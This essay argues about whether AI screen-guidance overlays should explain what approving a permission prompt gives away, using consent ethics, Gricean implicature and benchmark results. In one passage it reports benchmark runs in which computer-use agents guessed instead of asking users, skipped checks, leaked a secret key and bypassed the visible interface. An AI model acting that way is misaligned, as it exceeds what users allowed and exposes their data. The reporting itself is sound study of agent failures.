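# Should AI guidance overlays explain the consequences of an action before the user approves it?

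## AI guidance overlays and the permission prompts they meet

An AI guidance overlay is a program that marks where a computer user should click next. The user types or says what they want to do, such as changing a setting or adding a footer to a document. An AI model analyzes an image of the screen, and the overlay highlights the right button or menu with a box, an arrow or a moving pointer. The user does the clicking, unlike with computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate the mouse and keyboard themselves.

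Many ordinary tasks involve a permission prompt, a dialogue or settings switch through which a user gives software access to data, a device function or an account. Joining a video call brings up a request for the camera, and installing a printer may bring up one for administrator rights. An overlay can show a confused user which button to press to continue, but highlighting "Allow" doesn't show what the software will be able to do once the user approves. The user needs to know this to judge whether approving is wise, so designers have to decide whether the overlay should explain the consequences first.

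### How an overlay works

Clicky, a Mac overlay, is the easiest to examine because its developer, Farza (2026), published the code of an early version in *Hi, this is Clicky*. Flath worked through that code in *Point and Talk*. The user holds down two keys and speaks. When the user releases the keys, Clicky takes a screenshot of each monitor, shrinks it to at most 1,280 pixels a side, and sends it to Anthropic's model Claude with a transcript of the request and the last ten exchanges. Claude writes an ordinary reply, ending with a tag that contains the horizontal and vertical position of a control in the screenshot and a label of one to three words, such as "save button".

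Clicky strips out the tag and sends the rest of the reply to a speech service. It then scales the position up to the size of the display, flips the vertical axis because screenshot coordinates start at the top and macOS coordinates at the bottom, and adds an offset for the monitor. A blue triangle moves to the spot. It is drawn in a transparent window that floats above menus and pop-ups and lets the user's clicks pass through to the program underneath.

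Clicky does not read the underlying structure of the interface, so Claude finds the control from the image of the screen alone. At a permission prompt, Claude has the wording of the dialogue, whatever else is on the screen, the conversation so far and its general knowledge. None of these shows what the requesting program will do with the access.

After the user clicks, the screen changes and the cycle starts again, but the trigger for the next step differs by tool. Clicky waits for another spoken question. Ourguide, a second Mac overlay, takes a new screenshot when the user asks for the next step. PageGuide, a browser extension, temporarily monitors the user's clicks and advances the tutorial by itself. A PageGuide user can therefore reach a permission prompt as step five of seven without having asked about it.

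### What the products do now

Microsoft's overlay, Highlights, is part of Copilot Vision, which lets the company's Copilot assistant see a user's screen. Microsoft launched Highlights for US Windows users in June 2025. When the user asks "show me how", Copilot shows where to click inside the app, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Vision on Windows with Highlights now available in US* (2025). A preview version handled one app at a time, according to Thurrott's *Copilot Vision in Windows 11 Gets Two New Features in Insider Preview*.

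Microsoft now lets Copilot Vision users share two apps at once and type their questions instead of speaking. Copilot Vision may show a highlighting cursor, but it still "will not click, enter text, or scroll on your behalf". A separate workplace version requires a licence, works only in voice chats and also cannot manipulate anything on the screen. However, Giret (2026), in *Microsoft Introduces Unified Copilot Desktop App With Code and Autopilot Features*, reported the September launch of a single Copilot application that combines chat, coding and agents.

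Clicky has moved further beyond pure guidance. Farza left the early code public but made new work private in April 2026. According to *HeyClicky*, start-up investor Y Combinator's page on the company, the commercial product still talks people through what they are doing, but saying "HeyClicky Agent" starts an agent that works in the background. The product also connects to the user's Gmail, calendar and Notion notes, and Flath adds that it can click.

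Ourguide launched in January 2026. Its developer, eshaangulati, described its "Guide mode" in a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News. The mode highlights the next element to click in any Mac application. An early version combined a vision model trained on 2,300 screenshots with a second model that chose the icon. It located controls well but was too slow, so the developer replaced it with a simpler method that responds in under a second. It is unclear whether the product has changed since the launch.

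### Why the user does the clicking

Eshaangulati said the reason for leaving the click to the user was that computer-use agents were scoring in the mid-50s per cent on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop. The developer attributed this to models that "often know what to do but not what it looks like", so they misclick and stall, a problem that a person who can see the button does not have.

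The figure was low even then. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% in October 2025 and a system that made several attempts at each task at 72.6% that December. Other systems did score in the mid-50s, including Meituan's EvoCUA, at 56.7% in January. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best system 90.2%. The human baseline is 72.4%, according to gentic.news. The median task in the original benchmark takes a person about two minutes, roughly as long as the jobs people bring to an overlay. For jobs like that, frequent misclicking is no longer a good reason to prevent the agent from controlling the mouse.

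Misclicks are not the main problem in longer tasks either. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled human a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, fully completed 20.6% of them. Agents mostly handled individual actions well, but they lost track of stated constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. In one failure, an agent did misclick because a promotional pop-up kept moving, and it clicked where the close button had been when it took the screenshot. A highlight could become outdated in the same way, although the user would at least see that it was in the wrong place.

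*OSWorld 2.0* thus nearly reverses the Ourguide diagnosis. The models could find the button but couldn't reliably keep track of the task. Some runs also did damage. In one, an agent pushed a project to a code-hosting site and leaked a secret key in one of the files. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks.

Newer models do much better. Steel, which maintains another leaderboard, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as fully completing 41.7% of tasks, though with modified tasks and grading. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, but that score includes credit for partly finished work. OpenAI also says the model fills out forms and navigates web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026).

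So the case for having a human click now depends more on the user's judgement than on their ability to click the right spot. That is a reasonable case at a permission prompt, which exists to get a decision from the user. But it holds only if the user makes a decision, and someone who clicks wherever the highlight lands adds only a click that the model could have made itself.

### What a grant gives away

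Phone permission prompts are the most familiar kind. An app asks for access to the user's location, contacts, photos, camera or microphone, and both iOS and Android let the user limit some of these permissions, for example to one session or to times when the app is open. Camera access lets an app take pictures from then on, while contacts access lets it immediately copy the names and numbers of everyone in the address book without those people's consent.

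Administrator approval is broader and vaguer. Windows shows the program's name and publisher and prompts the user to allow or refuse changes to the device; a Mac typically prompts for an administrator's password. A program with these rights can install other software, change system settings and read other users' files. Neither prompt lists which of these the program will do.

Account access usually works through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. The user signs in with, say, Google, sees a list of the permissions requested, and approves. Google gives the requesting service a token, a string of characters that lets it access the account from its own computers, often long after the user has closed the page. One request to a mail account may cover only reading messages, while another covers reading, sending and permanently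 deleting them, and the two consent screens look much alike.

The browser notification permission grants the least access. It lets a website show messages on the user's desktop, often even when its page is closed, but gives it no access to files or accounts. Scammers value the permission because a notification can imitate a virus warning from the operating system.

Accessibility and screen-recording access are at the other extreme. Screen recording lets a program capture what other programs display, including messages and bank balances. Accessibility access, which exists so that people with disabilities can use alternative controls, can let a program read other programs' windows and send them clicks and keystrokes. Android malware has used it to approve further permissions for itself.

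A user can withdraw most of these grants in a minute or so. Withdrawal works forwards only.

| Grant | How the user undoes it | What undoing does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Phone permission | A switch in the phone's settings | Contacts, photos or locations the app has already uploaded |
| Administrator approval | No single switch: remove the program, then find and reverse its changes, or reinstall the system | Files the program has read or sent elsewhere |
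| Account access through OAuth | Disconnect the service on the account's security page | Mail and files the service has downloaded, and messages it has sent |
| Browser notifications | Block the site in the browser's settings | Money or passwords the user gave up after a fake alert |
| Accessibility access | A switch in the system settings | Text the program has read and actions it has taken |
| Screen recording | A switch in the system settings | Images the program has already captured |

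In the European Union and some other places, a user can also ask a company to delete the data it holds. This may help if the company obeys the law, but not if someone has stolen the data.

Overlays also need some of the strongest permissions. Farza lists microphone, accessibility, screen recording and screen content among Clicky's requirements, and tells users to "grant the permissions it asks for, and you're good". The stated purpose of accessibility access is a keyboard shortcut, and Flath, who read the code, found that Clicky uses it for nothing else. But the Mac's accessibility setting allows far more than a shortcut, so a user who relied only on the stated reason would understand what this version of Clicky does with the access but have a poor idea of what else they had allowed.

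### Guided prompts and agent approval prompts

Much of the recent research on AI and user consent concerns a different situation, the agent approval prompt, in which an AI agent asks the user to allow an action that the agent will carry out itself. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's proposals. Each made 12 approve-or-deny decisions, using one of four interfaces that differed in the facts they showed or how they organised them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) showed participants 18 actions by an AI assistant, 11 that the task required and 7 that went beyond it.

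The maker of an agent writes its approval prompt and can include the exact details of the proposed action, as three of the four interfaces in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* did. An overlay that guides someone through another program's prompt is in a weaker position, because its maker controls neither the prompt nor the program behind it, and the overlay works from a screenshot.

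App and website permissions also tend to be broader than agent approvals, which often cover one action, such as sending a particular email. A permission commonly gives access until the user withdraws it, for uses that nobody has specified yet, so its consequences are harder to describe.

Findings about agent approval prompts should apply best to guidance overlays when they are about people, for example how closely someone reads a dialogue in the middle of a task. They apply less well when the benefit came from information that only the agent's maker could supply. A product such as HeyClicky, which both guides and acts, may put the same user in both situations.

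### What overlay makers say about sensitive screens

Microsoft's support pages for Copilot Vision and Farza's description of Clicky mention permissions that the overlays themselves need. These documents and the launch posts for Ourguide don't mention permission prompts from other programs, and they give no rule for when the overlay should explain an approval, warn about it or decline to highlight the button.

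The overlays' privacy measures mostly concern what the overlay itself sees. Microsoft asks users to acknowledge a privacy notice before first use and blocks analysis of harmful or copy-protected content. For the workplace version, it also warns that switching windows too quickly can produce an answer about the wrong screen, which would matter if a prompt had just appeared. Eshaangulati says that Ourguide filters out personal information and then processes each screenshot on secure remote hardware. This seems to conflict with the developer's claim on Product Hunt's *Ourguide* page that "nothing is stored or shared". One Hacker News commenter noticed that the product's website featured the request "How do I export my passwords?" and asked what the software would capture if a user then opened the file.

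All of this protects the screenshot but doesn't help the user with the decision, and the makers' own examples come close to decisions where users need help. Microsoft suggested that preview users share the Windows Settings window and ask how to turn on Night light, a harmless display option, but the same window has the switches for camera, microphone and location access. Ourguide's sample tasks include creating a public S3 bucket, which is a folder on Amazon's cloud service that anyone on the internet can read. Amazon blocks public access to new buckets by default, so the user has to turn off the block and tick a box to acknowledge the exposure. A purely navigational overlay would highlight that box like any other. Commenters wanted the product for a 99-year-old grandfather, for a mother's computer, and for older people facing "common issues like pop ups".

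Flath quotes passages from Clicky's instructions to Claude. Under these instructions, Claude should answer in one or two sentences by default, end by suggesting something more ambitious to try, and skip pointing when it would not help. The quoted passages contain nothing about approvals. Claude might still add a warning without being instructed to when a user asks where to click on a permission prompt, and so might the models behind the other products, but the products' makers have not publicly committed to such warnings.

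## Showing where a button is versus judging whether to press it

Suppose someone asks an overlay how to set a morning alarm. While they are setting it, the clock app requests microphone access so that they can turn off alarms by saying "Stop". The example comes from *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study of how AI agents respond to permission prompts on Android phones. Macs and iPhones show similar prompts, in which the app's developer gives a short reason for the request, called a purpose string. The clock app's reason is true, because the app does have voice control. But the alarm will ring without microphone access, and the user can stop it by tapping the screen.

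An overlay could give five kinds of help here. The wording in the table is only illustrative.

| Kind of help | Question it answers | Overlay's output at the microphone prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where is the control? | A box around "Allow" |
| Function | What does the control do? | "This button gives the clock app permission to use your microphone." |
| Consequences | What follows from pressing it? | "The app will be able to use the microphone until you turn the permission off. You will be able to stop alarms by voice." |
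| Fit | Does pressing it serve this user's goal? | "Your alarm will work without this." |
| Recommendation | What should the user do? | "Choose 'Deny' unless you want to stop alarms by voice." |

A highlight by itself gives only the location. The statement of consequences, if the user sees it before approving, is a consequence explanation.

### Where the five kinds of help come apart

An overlay can mark the correct button but describe its function incorrectly. For example, it might box the button and add a note that pressing it saves the alarm, leaving the user unaware that they had given the app anything.

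It could also describe the function correctly but get the consequences wrong, for example by adding that the app will listen only while an alarm is ringing. This mistake is easy to make because voice commands are the only use given in the purpose string. But, as with Clicky's keyboard shortcut, the permission allows more than the stated use.

An accurate description of the consequences can still leave out the fact the user most needs. Someone with an early flight may understand that the clock app will have access to the microphone and still wonder whether the alarm will ring if they refuse. They will probably approve to be safe. To help them, the overlay needs information about how the app works, which isn't in the prompt. In another scenario from the same study, the clock app asks to send notifications, and the alarm does need that permission, but a highlight on "Allow" would look the same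 on both prompts.

Finally, an overlay can be right about whether a task needs a permission and still give bad advice, because good advice depends on what the user cares about, and a screenshot shows little of that. An alarm app works without the microphone, but "choose Deny" is poor advice for a person with severe arthritis who would love to stop the alarm by voice. A quiz app may refuse to open without access to the user's contacts, but the user may not think the quiz is worth sharing them for.

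An overlay could recommend "Deny" without explaining why. A user in a hurry might prefer this, but they would have no way to check whether the advice was good.

Research on software help can easily miss the question of whether to act. In *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, Hao, Sun and colleagues (2026) watched nine people use two unfamiliar data tools and sorted the 159 moments when they got stuck into six questions: what is this (40 cases), where is it (31), how do I do this (25), what should I do next (25), why did that happen (23) and can the tool do this at all (15). Highlighting mainly answers "where is it", which accounts for about a fifth of the cases. None of the six questions is about whether an action is wise. Even the people asking "what should I do next" wanted to know how to continue.

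The choice of tools probably explains the gap. One tool draws charts and the other trains small neural networks for demonstration, so a wrong click does little more than waste the user's time. Help with finding controls and understanding what they do is valuable in such software. Hao and colleagues also built a browser extension that adds highlights and explanatory labels to a web page, and 12 people finished tasks 25% faster with it than with a chat-based assistant and were more accurate (100% against 91.7%). These results alone give designers no reason to add guidance on whether to approve a permission.

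### Is a highlight on "Allow" advice?

An overlay's maker might argue that a highlight only shows where a button is and recommends nothing. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Grice explained how a reply can convey more than its literal content. In one of his examples, a driver beside a stopped car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but his reply would be irrelevant if he thought it was closed, so the driver can infer that it is open, or at least may be. Grice called this a conversational implicature. The listener works it out by assuming that the speaker is trying to help, and it can be false even when the speaker's words are true.

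Grice noted that people expect help to be relevant even when it is given without words. Someone mixing a cake expects a helper to hand over things that are useful at that stage. A highlight is also wordless help. If a user asks how to set an alarm, and the overlay boxes "Allow" on a microphone request and leaves "Deny" unmarked, the user infers that the alarm needs the microphone, because approval would otherwise be an odd next step. That inference is false, even though the box is in the right place. The user may also infer that approving is safe, since a helpful guide would presumably not point at something harmful without comment.

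Grice's definition depends on what the speaker thinks, and it isn't clear that an overlay thinks anything, but the user can still draw the inference. People draw a similar inference from default options. In McKenzie and colleagues' *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), participants in experiments on organ donation and retirement saving treated a default as a sign of what the policymaker favoured. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a pre-registered replication with 602 people in the United States, confirmed the finding.

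The comparison is imperfect because a default takes effect if the person does nothing, while a highlighted button still needs a click. But in both cases, someone who seems to know the options has singled one out. The replication also found that people drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitude even when there was no default, so an overlay may not seem neutral even without the highlight.

One could reply that the user asked only how to proceed, and that a shop assistant who tells a customer where the cigarettes are hasn't recommended smoking. Financial regulators have faced the same argument, because British law regulates investment advice more strictly than information. Under *PERG 8.28 Advice or information* (2018), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a factual answer to a purely factual question may be no more than information. But it also matters whether the customer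 could reasonably have understood the answer as advice, and whether the adviser used a value judgement to select the information. The FCA's *8.30B Personal recommendations* (2023) gives the example of a firm that implicitly recommends an investment by presenting several and highlighting one with a phrase such as "people like you tend to buy this product".

The test is a sensible one for overlays, even though these rules don't cover permission prompts and the example highlights an option with a phrase rather than a box on a screen. The "only asked how" reply is weak by that test in the alarm case. The user never asked how to give the app microphone access, and the alarm works whichever button they press, so the request gives the overlay no reason to mark "Allow" over "Deny". The reply is much stronger at the notifications prompt, where only "Allow" gets the user what they asked for.

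American courts draw a similar line for staff who help people without lawyers. A clerk may explain how to raise an issue with the court but not whether raising it is wise. According to *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (2022), 38 states and the District of Columbia have adopted guidance or training based on this distinction. The clerk is also supposed to ask what information the person needs in order to decide, and may set out the person's options and the steps for each. An overlay that boxes one of two buttons without helping the user decide provides less than this, so the courts' practice is not a clear precedent for it.

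The courts' reason for withholding advice doesn't apply to overlays either. Clerks have to stay impartial between two sides of a case, while an overlay has only one user to serve. Even impartial officials can be at fault for leaving out an important fact. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the US Supreme Court found that a trial court had violated due process when it jailed a parent over unpaid child support, in part because it hadn't given the parent notice that inability to pay was a defence.

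A highlight on "Allow" is implied advice when the user has asked for help with a task and hasn't already chosen to grant the permission. Grice observed that a speaker can cancel an implied meaning by adding a clause. An overlay could do this fairly easily by marking both buttons and adding that the alarm works either way. A general notice that highlights are not advice would probably be much less effective. The FCA considers a legalistic disclaimer unlikely to be enough and wants firms to explain the limits of their service prominently and clearly.

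### Experts, direct requests and fraud

A system administrator installing the same screen-sharing program on a tenth Mac only needs to be shown where the right switch is, because the administrator already knows what it does. Extra explanation would be a fault, much as Grice expects a helper to hand over four screws, not six, when the job needs four.

A single "beginner" or "advanced" mode for everything would be too crude for permissions, because a person can know Excel thoroughly and have no idea what an add-in will be able to read once they approve it. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Struggle to Success*, suggest such modes for an assistant they built for blind computer users, after one participant couldn't tell whether to press the keys of a shortcut together or in sequence.

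A user who asks, "How do I let the clock app use my microphone?" has already decided to grant access, so highlighting "Allow" implies very little about whether they should. Granting access is their stated goal, but it may not serve their underlying one, because people often ask about the step they think they need. If this user believes that the alarm won't ring without the microphone, the highlight shows them how to grant access but doesn't correct the mistake. One sentence explaining that the alarm will ring without it would. Advising against the grant would go too far, since the user may simply want to stop alarms by voice.

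A fraudster can dictate a question like that. For example, a caller might claim to be from the user's bank, persuade them to install a remote-support program and tell them to ask the overlay how to turn on screen recording and accessibility access. The overlay can find both switches and describe them correctly. It may even be right that granting access serves the user's stated goal of letting the caller "secure the account", but the caller supplied that goal. To recommend refusing, the overlay would need some sign of the phone call, which doesn't appear on the screen.

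An accurate explanation of the consequences is the same whatever the user's goal. Here, the overlay would tell the user that the person at the other end will be able to see the bank balance and click on things, which conflicts with the caller's story. A frightened user might not act on that, and the caller may have an answer ready. But the administrator and the victim could type the same words, so an overlay can't tell from the request alone when directions are enough.

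### Guidance for screen-reader users

A blind user can't see a box on the screen, so the overlay has to put the location into words, usually as keys to press. Blind users generally work with a screen reader, a program that speaks the contents of the screen one item at a time. It can read out a permission prompt if the developer has labelled the parts properly. But a blind user who hears "press Tab twice, then Enter" may approve the request before the screen reader has read out the purpose string or the other button, which a sighted user following a box to "Allow" at least has in view.

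Spoken directions help people get things done. Chen and colleagues built AskEase, an assistant that works with the Windows screen reader NVDA and gives keyboard instructions based on a screenshot, software documentation and the user's questions so far. If the user gets stuck, it also draws on recent keystrokes and speech output. Twelve blind participants attempted unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel. On average, they completed 1.5 out of 2 tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools, such as search engines and chatbots.

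AskEase often needed more than one attempt, though. When two of the researchers tested it separately with the display turned off, its first answer was enough for 18 of 45 tasks. Another 25 succeeded after up to three requests for revised directions. Retrying is fine for page numbers, but at a permission prompt the first wrong step may already have granted the access. AskEase also invented menu paths and keyboard shortcuts when a tester tried to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" privacy setting.

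One participant was wary of AskEase at first because other assistants had misled him, but he grew more confident as its answers proved helpful. Users soon find out whether directions work, so this is a reasonable way to judge them. It works poorly for advice about permissions, because an app that misuses the microphone shows no error message. After many correct directions, users could come to trust the assistant's advice about permissions even though nobody has checked it.

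Checking each step is also hard work for blind users. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind people get technical support, one participant described trying each step, waiting for the screen reader to read back the result, and sometimes undoing the step to be sure. Another repeated a wrong instruction two or three times, thinking they had missed something. Undoing a step is a bad way to test whether granting a permission was safe, because the app may have copied data before the user revoked access. Blind users therefore have an especially strong reason to want to know the consequences before they approve an action. They would want the explanation to be short, since four participants complained that AI answers were too long even after they had asked for short steps.

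*Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) presents NeXUI, a benchmark that scores directions and explanations separately. Its 225 tasks are for AI agents that operate web pages on behalf of blind and visually impaired people and explain each step as they go. In 43 tasks, the agent must stop and ask for confirmation before an important action. For example, it may fill in payment details but must not press the final button. An agent that goes ahead without asking fails the task, however well it did up to that point.

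Patapati tested three models on 25 validation tasks. The explanation score is an average, and higher is better.

| Model | Tasks completed | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44% | 0.74 |

So the best model completed 11 tasks, one more than the runner-up. All three models belong to Google's Flash family, which is built for speed and low cost, so the results don't show what the strongest models can do. The models also worked only from text descriptions of each page, while overlays such as Clicky depend on screenshots. Each task accepts only one sequence of actions, so an agent that found another valid route would fail. The completion rates may therefore be too low.

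The explanation score is higher when an explanation matches the action the agent chose, refers to what is on the current page, connects the action to the user's goal and is concise. It also covers whether the agent tells the user when confirmation is required. NeXUI can compare the agent's prediction of an action's result with the next page if the prediction is in a structured form. Of the five kinds of help, this mostly tests function, along with immediate consequences. It can't test later consequences, such as what an app does with a microphone next month.

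The score's requirement that an explanation link the action to the user's goal is also weaker than a requirement that the action fit that goal. An agent could press "Allow" on the clock app's request and explain that it is granting microphone access to continue setting the alarm. The explanation would match the action, the page and the goal, and the next page would show the alarm screen as predicted. Unless the task's own rules marked the grant as needing confirmation, the agent could score well without anyone checking whether the alarm needed the microphone.

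## What informed consent requires when a permission is granted

Pressing "Allow" gives an app access even if the user doesn't understand the request. Patients can also sign consent forms without understanding them, and most of the thinking about what makes an approval genuine comes from medical ethics.

Writers on medical consent commonly divide informed consent into five elements: someone discloses information about a procedure, and the patient understands it, acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and agrees. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, accept this as a list of parts but argue that the term has two meanings. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally gives someone permission to act, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control. The second is approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A mature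 fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorise a procedure without satisfying the rules, because they require a parent's signature. An adult who signs a consent form without reading it satisfies the rules but has not given autonomous authorisation.

A permission prompt checks only that someone tapped "Allow". Anyone who can reach the screen can do that, including a young child, so a granted permission is weak evidence that the phone's owner gave informed consent.

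Disclosure alone isn't consent either. Beauchamp and Faden describe a 1982 survey in which only 26% of US physicians mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when explaining what informed consent meant to them. Most seem to have thought of it as telling the patient about the treatment. An overlay designer could make the same mistake by adding a sentence of explanation and assuming the next click is informed.

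Friedman, Felten and Millett adapted the medical conditions for informed consent to websites and browsers in *Informed Consent Online* (2000). Their model has five parts: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. A later version adds minimal distraction, because every request for consent interrupts what the user is doing. According to *Meaningful digital consent*, the model draws on Faden and Beauchamp's work and on the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics from the 1970s. Everyday Ethics' *Model for Informed Consent Online* lists the accompanying design steps, which are to avoid jargon, describe choices by their potential effects instead of their technical mechanisms, and test whether people understand the result. A consequence explanation gives the effect of granting a permission such as "access to the microphone", which names only a mechanism.

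### The five conditions at a permission prompt

The clock app's prompt discloses the app's name, the microphone request and the stated reason for that request. Thomson and Caceres (2018), two Mozilla employees who applied the Belmont Report's conditions to web permissions, say the information condition demands complete information. No prompt could literally meet that demand, because nobody can list everything an app might do with a microphone. Beauchamp and Faden reject "full disclosure and complete understanding" as a criterion for this reason, and require only the material facts. The clock app's purpose string omits at least two material facts: the alarm rings without the microphone, and the permission isn't limited to hearing "Stop".

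Beauchamp and Faden also give a longer, seven-part list in which the patient receives a recommendation as well as information. Permission prompts normally make no recommendation. The app's developer wants the user to grant the permission, and the operating system is neutral.

Displaying text can't guarantee that a user understands a permission, and some users understand it without the text. For example, a system administrator who knows what screen recording involves can give informed consent without reading the prompt.

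Voluntariness is harder to judge. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A quiz app that won't open without access to the user's contacts isn't coercive by that definition, because the user loses only the quiz. An employer's app that demands location access comes closer if the user could lose their job for refusing. Beauchamp and Faden also exclude agreement under influences that "engineer the outcome", which might cover an app that repeats its request every day until the user gives in. Highlighting "Allow" is much milder, since the user can still choose "Deny". But voluntariness comes in degrees, and the highlight could reduce it a little by making refusal look like a mistake.

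Competence means being able to understand and make this particular decision. Being old or new to computers doesn't make someone incompetent. One commenter wanted Ourguide for a 99-year-old grandfather, who may be able to decide who gets his photos once somebody describes the request in ordinary words. A six-year-old may not be able to, and neither the prompt nor the overlay can reliably detect who is at the screen. A better explanation won't solve that problem, though a parent's approval might.

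A click alone doesn't meet the condition of agreement. On Beauchamp and Faden's account, authorising something takes more than going along with a proposal, and people have to understand that they are authorising it. Suppose a tutorial marks "Allow" as step five of seven, and the user presses it as they pressed the previous four buttons, thinking that it saves the alarm. They have followed an instruction without authorising the app to use the microphone, although the phone will record that they did authorise it. An overlay threatens this condition more directly than the others. A user without an overlay is less likely to fail it, because they have to look for the button themselves.

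### Three standards for what to disclose

If only material facts matter, someone has to decide which facts are material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards from medicine for deciding this, and they lead to different answers for the microphone prompt.

| Standard | What it requires | At the microphone prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | What people in the field customarily mention | The app's name, the microphone and the purpose string |
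| Reasonable person | What a reasonable person would find pertinent | Also that the alarm rings without the microphone, and that the permission is not limited to alarms |
| Individual | What this person would find pertinent, given their own values | For a therapist whose phone sits on the desk during sessions, also whether the app can record then and where the sound goes |

The professional standard requires nothing beyond what the prompt already displays. It also lets an industry decide how much it must disclose. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from it in medicine, partly because doctors had no settled convention about what to tell patients. Overlay makers also seem to lack a settled convention about what to tell users.

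The individual standard fits the purpose of consent best because the decision belongs to this user, not an average one. But an overlay can't determine from a screenshot that the phone's owner is a therapist, or where the sound would go. It could prompt the user for details about their work or store earlier conversations, but either would mean collecting more information about the user to protect their privacy.

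The reasonable-person standard is therefore the most practical default. In the alarm case it requires only two short facts, which an overlay can supply without any personal information. Its weakness is that the therapist gets an explanation written for somebody else. An overlay can partly make up for this because, unlike a prompt, it can answer follow-up questions.

A more radical view is that nobody has to disclose the risks in advance. The philosophers Manson and O'Neill have argued that patients' protection and trust depend on ready access to the relevant information if they suspect abuse. A phone's privacy settings offer something like this, but such access works badly for a microphone because the owner may not suspect misuse until it is too late.

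### How well people understand prompts

The best-known measurements come from Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online. They also interviewed 25 people and watched them install apps on their own phones, without telling them beforehand the study was about security.

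Few people looked at the list of permissions. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app. Four looked at the list, ten knew about it but ignored it, and ten didn't know it was there. Three of the ten who ignored it said they used to look.

Comprehension was poor too. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions, chosen at random from a set of eleven, about what a permission allows. Only 8 of 302 people got all three right, and the average score was 21%. To count as right, an answer had to include every correct choice and no wrong ones. But 53% of answers included at least one correct choice, so many people had a rough idea of the permission but were wrong about its scope.

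The camera question is closest to the alarm case. Only 37% of those who answered it realised that the permission lets an app take pictures at any time. Someone who expects an app to use the camera only when they press the shutter may well expect a clock to listen only for "Stop".

People also overestimated what permissions allowed. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it allowed the app to charge their credit card. One interviewee thought access to his contacts included his passwords. An accurate explanation would sometimes make a user more willing to approve, which would be an improvement.

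Knowing the app didn't help much. Interviewees who described the permissions of an app they had recently used got 39% of them right on average. One woman asked what the permission to send text messages meant and repeated the researchers' explanation correctly, but soon afterwards said that her app, which had the permission, couldn't send texts. Felt and colleagues concluded that users can't give informed consent if they don't realise the risks, and recommended that warnings describe risks instead of phone resources.

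Since 2015, Android has asked for sensitive permissions while the app is running, often when the app first needs them. The 17% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to current prompts, which are almost impossible to overlook because they block the screen. But users can notice a prompt without reading it, and the newer prompts still mostly name a resource, such as the microphone.

More recent studies of other consent screens suggest that better presentation helps but doesn't solve most of the problem. *User-friendly yet rarely read* (2022) tested a redesigned privacy authorisation for a health insurer's chatbot. Simpler language helped the people who read it, but most users still missed important information until the researchers asked them to look again.

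Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents to review the privacy policy of a learning website for young children and take a six-question quiz, with five correct answers needed to pass. In the most successful of six formats, parents read the policy and then a slideshow that kept each slide up for at least five seconds. In that group, 41.7% passed on the first attempt. In the groups where parents could consent regardless of their score, 97.3% of those who failed consented.

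That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. These parents had seen the correct answers by the time they decided, so some of them may have understood the policy when they agreed to it. They were also playing a role on a website that the researchers had built, so refusing would have protected nobody. And a privacy policy is far longer than a permission prompt, so two sentences about a microphone should be easier to understand.

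### The argument for a duty to explain

The case for making overlays explain consequences has four premises:

1. A valid approval requires the user to understand the material consequences.
2. Permission prompts often fail to give the user that understanding.
3. An overlay that points at "Allow" helps to bring about the approval.
4. Anyone who helps to bring about an approval, and can inform the user cheaply and correctly, should do so.

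If all four are true, an overlay that points at "Allow" should explain the material consequences whenever it can do so easily and correctly. The duty would fall on the company that makes the overlay, because that company decides how the overlay behaves.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a version of the first premise, that people who consent must understand what they are authorising. In 1963, for example, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained, so even patients who agreed to an injection had not agreed to receive cancer cells. Bromwich and Millum (2013) begin with this case but argue that consent can be valid when the person hasn't understood everything the other side ought to disclose. The premise should therefore cover only a few central facts.

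Some philosophers go further and hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. On their view, a user who ignores a clear prompt has still consented, so the first premise is false as it stands. But the argument can be restated in terms of opportunity, because a prompt that omits a material fact gives the user no opportunity to learn it, however carefully they read. An overlay's explanation would provide that opportunity.

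On another view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Keren and Lev, consent stays valid if people know that they understand little and suspend judgement accordingly. Many users know they don't understand the prompt and rely on the overlay. But this reliance makes sense only if the overlay has assessed the request rather than just located the button.

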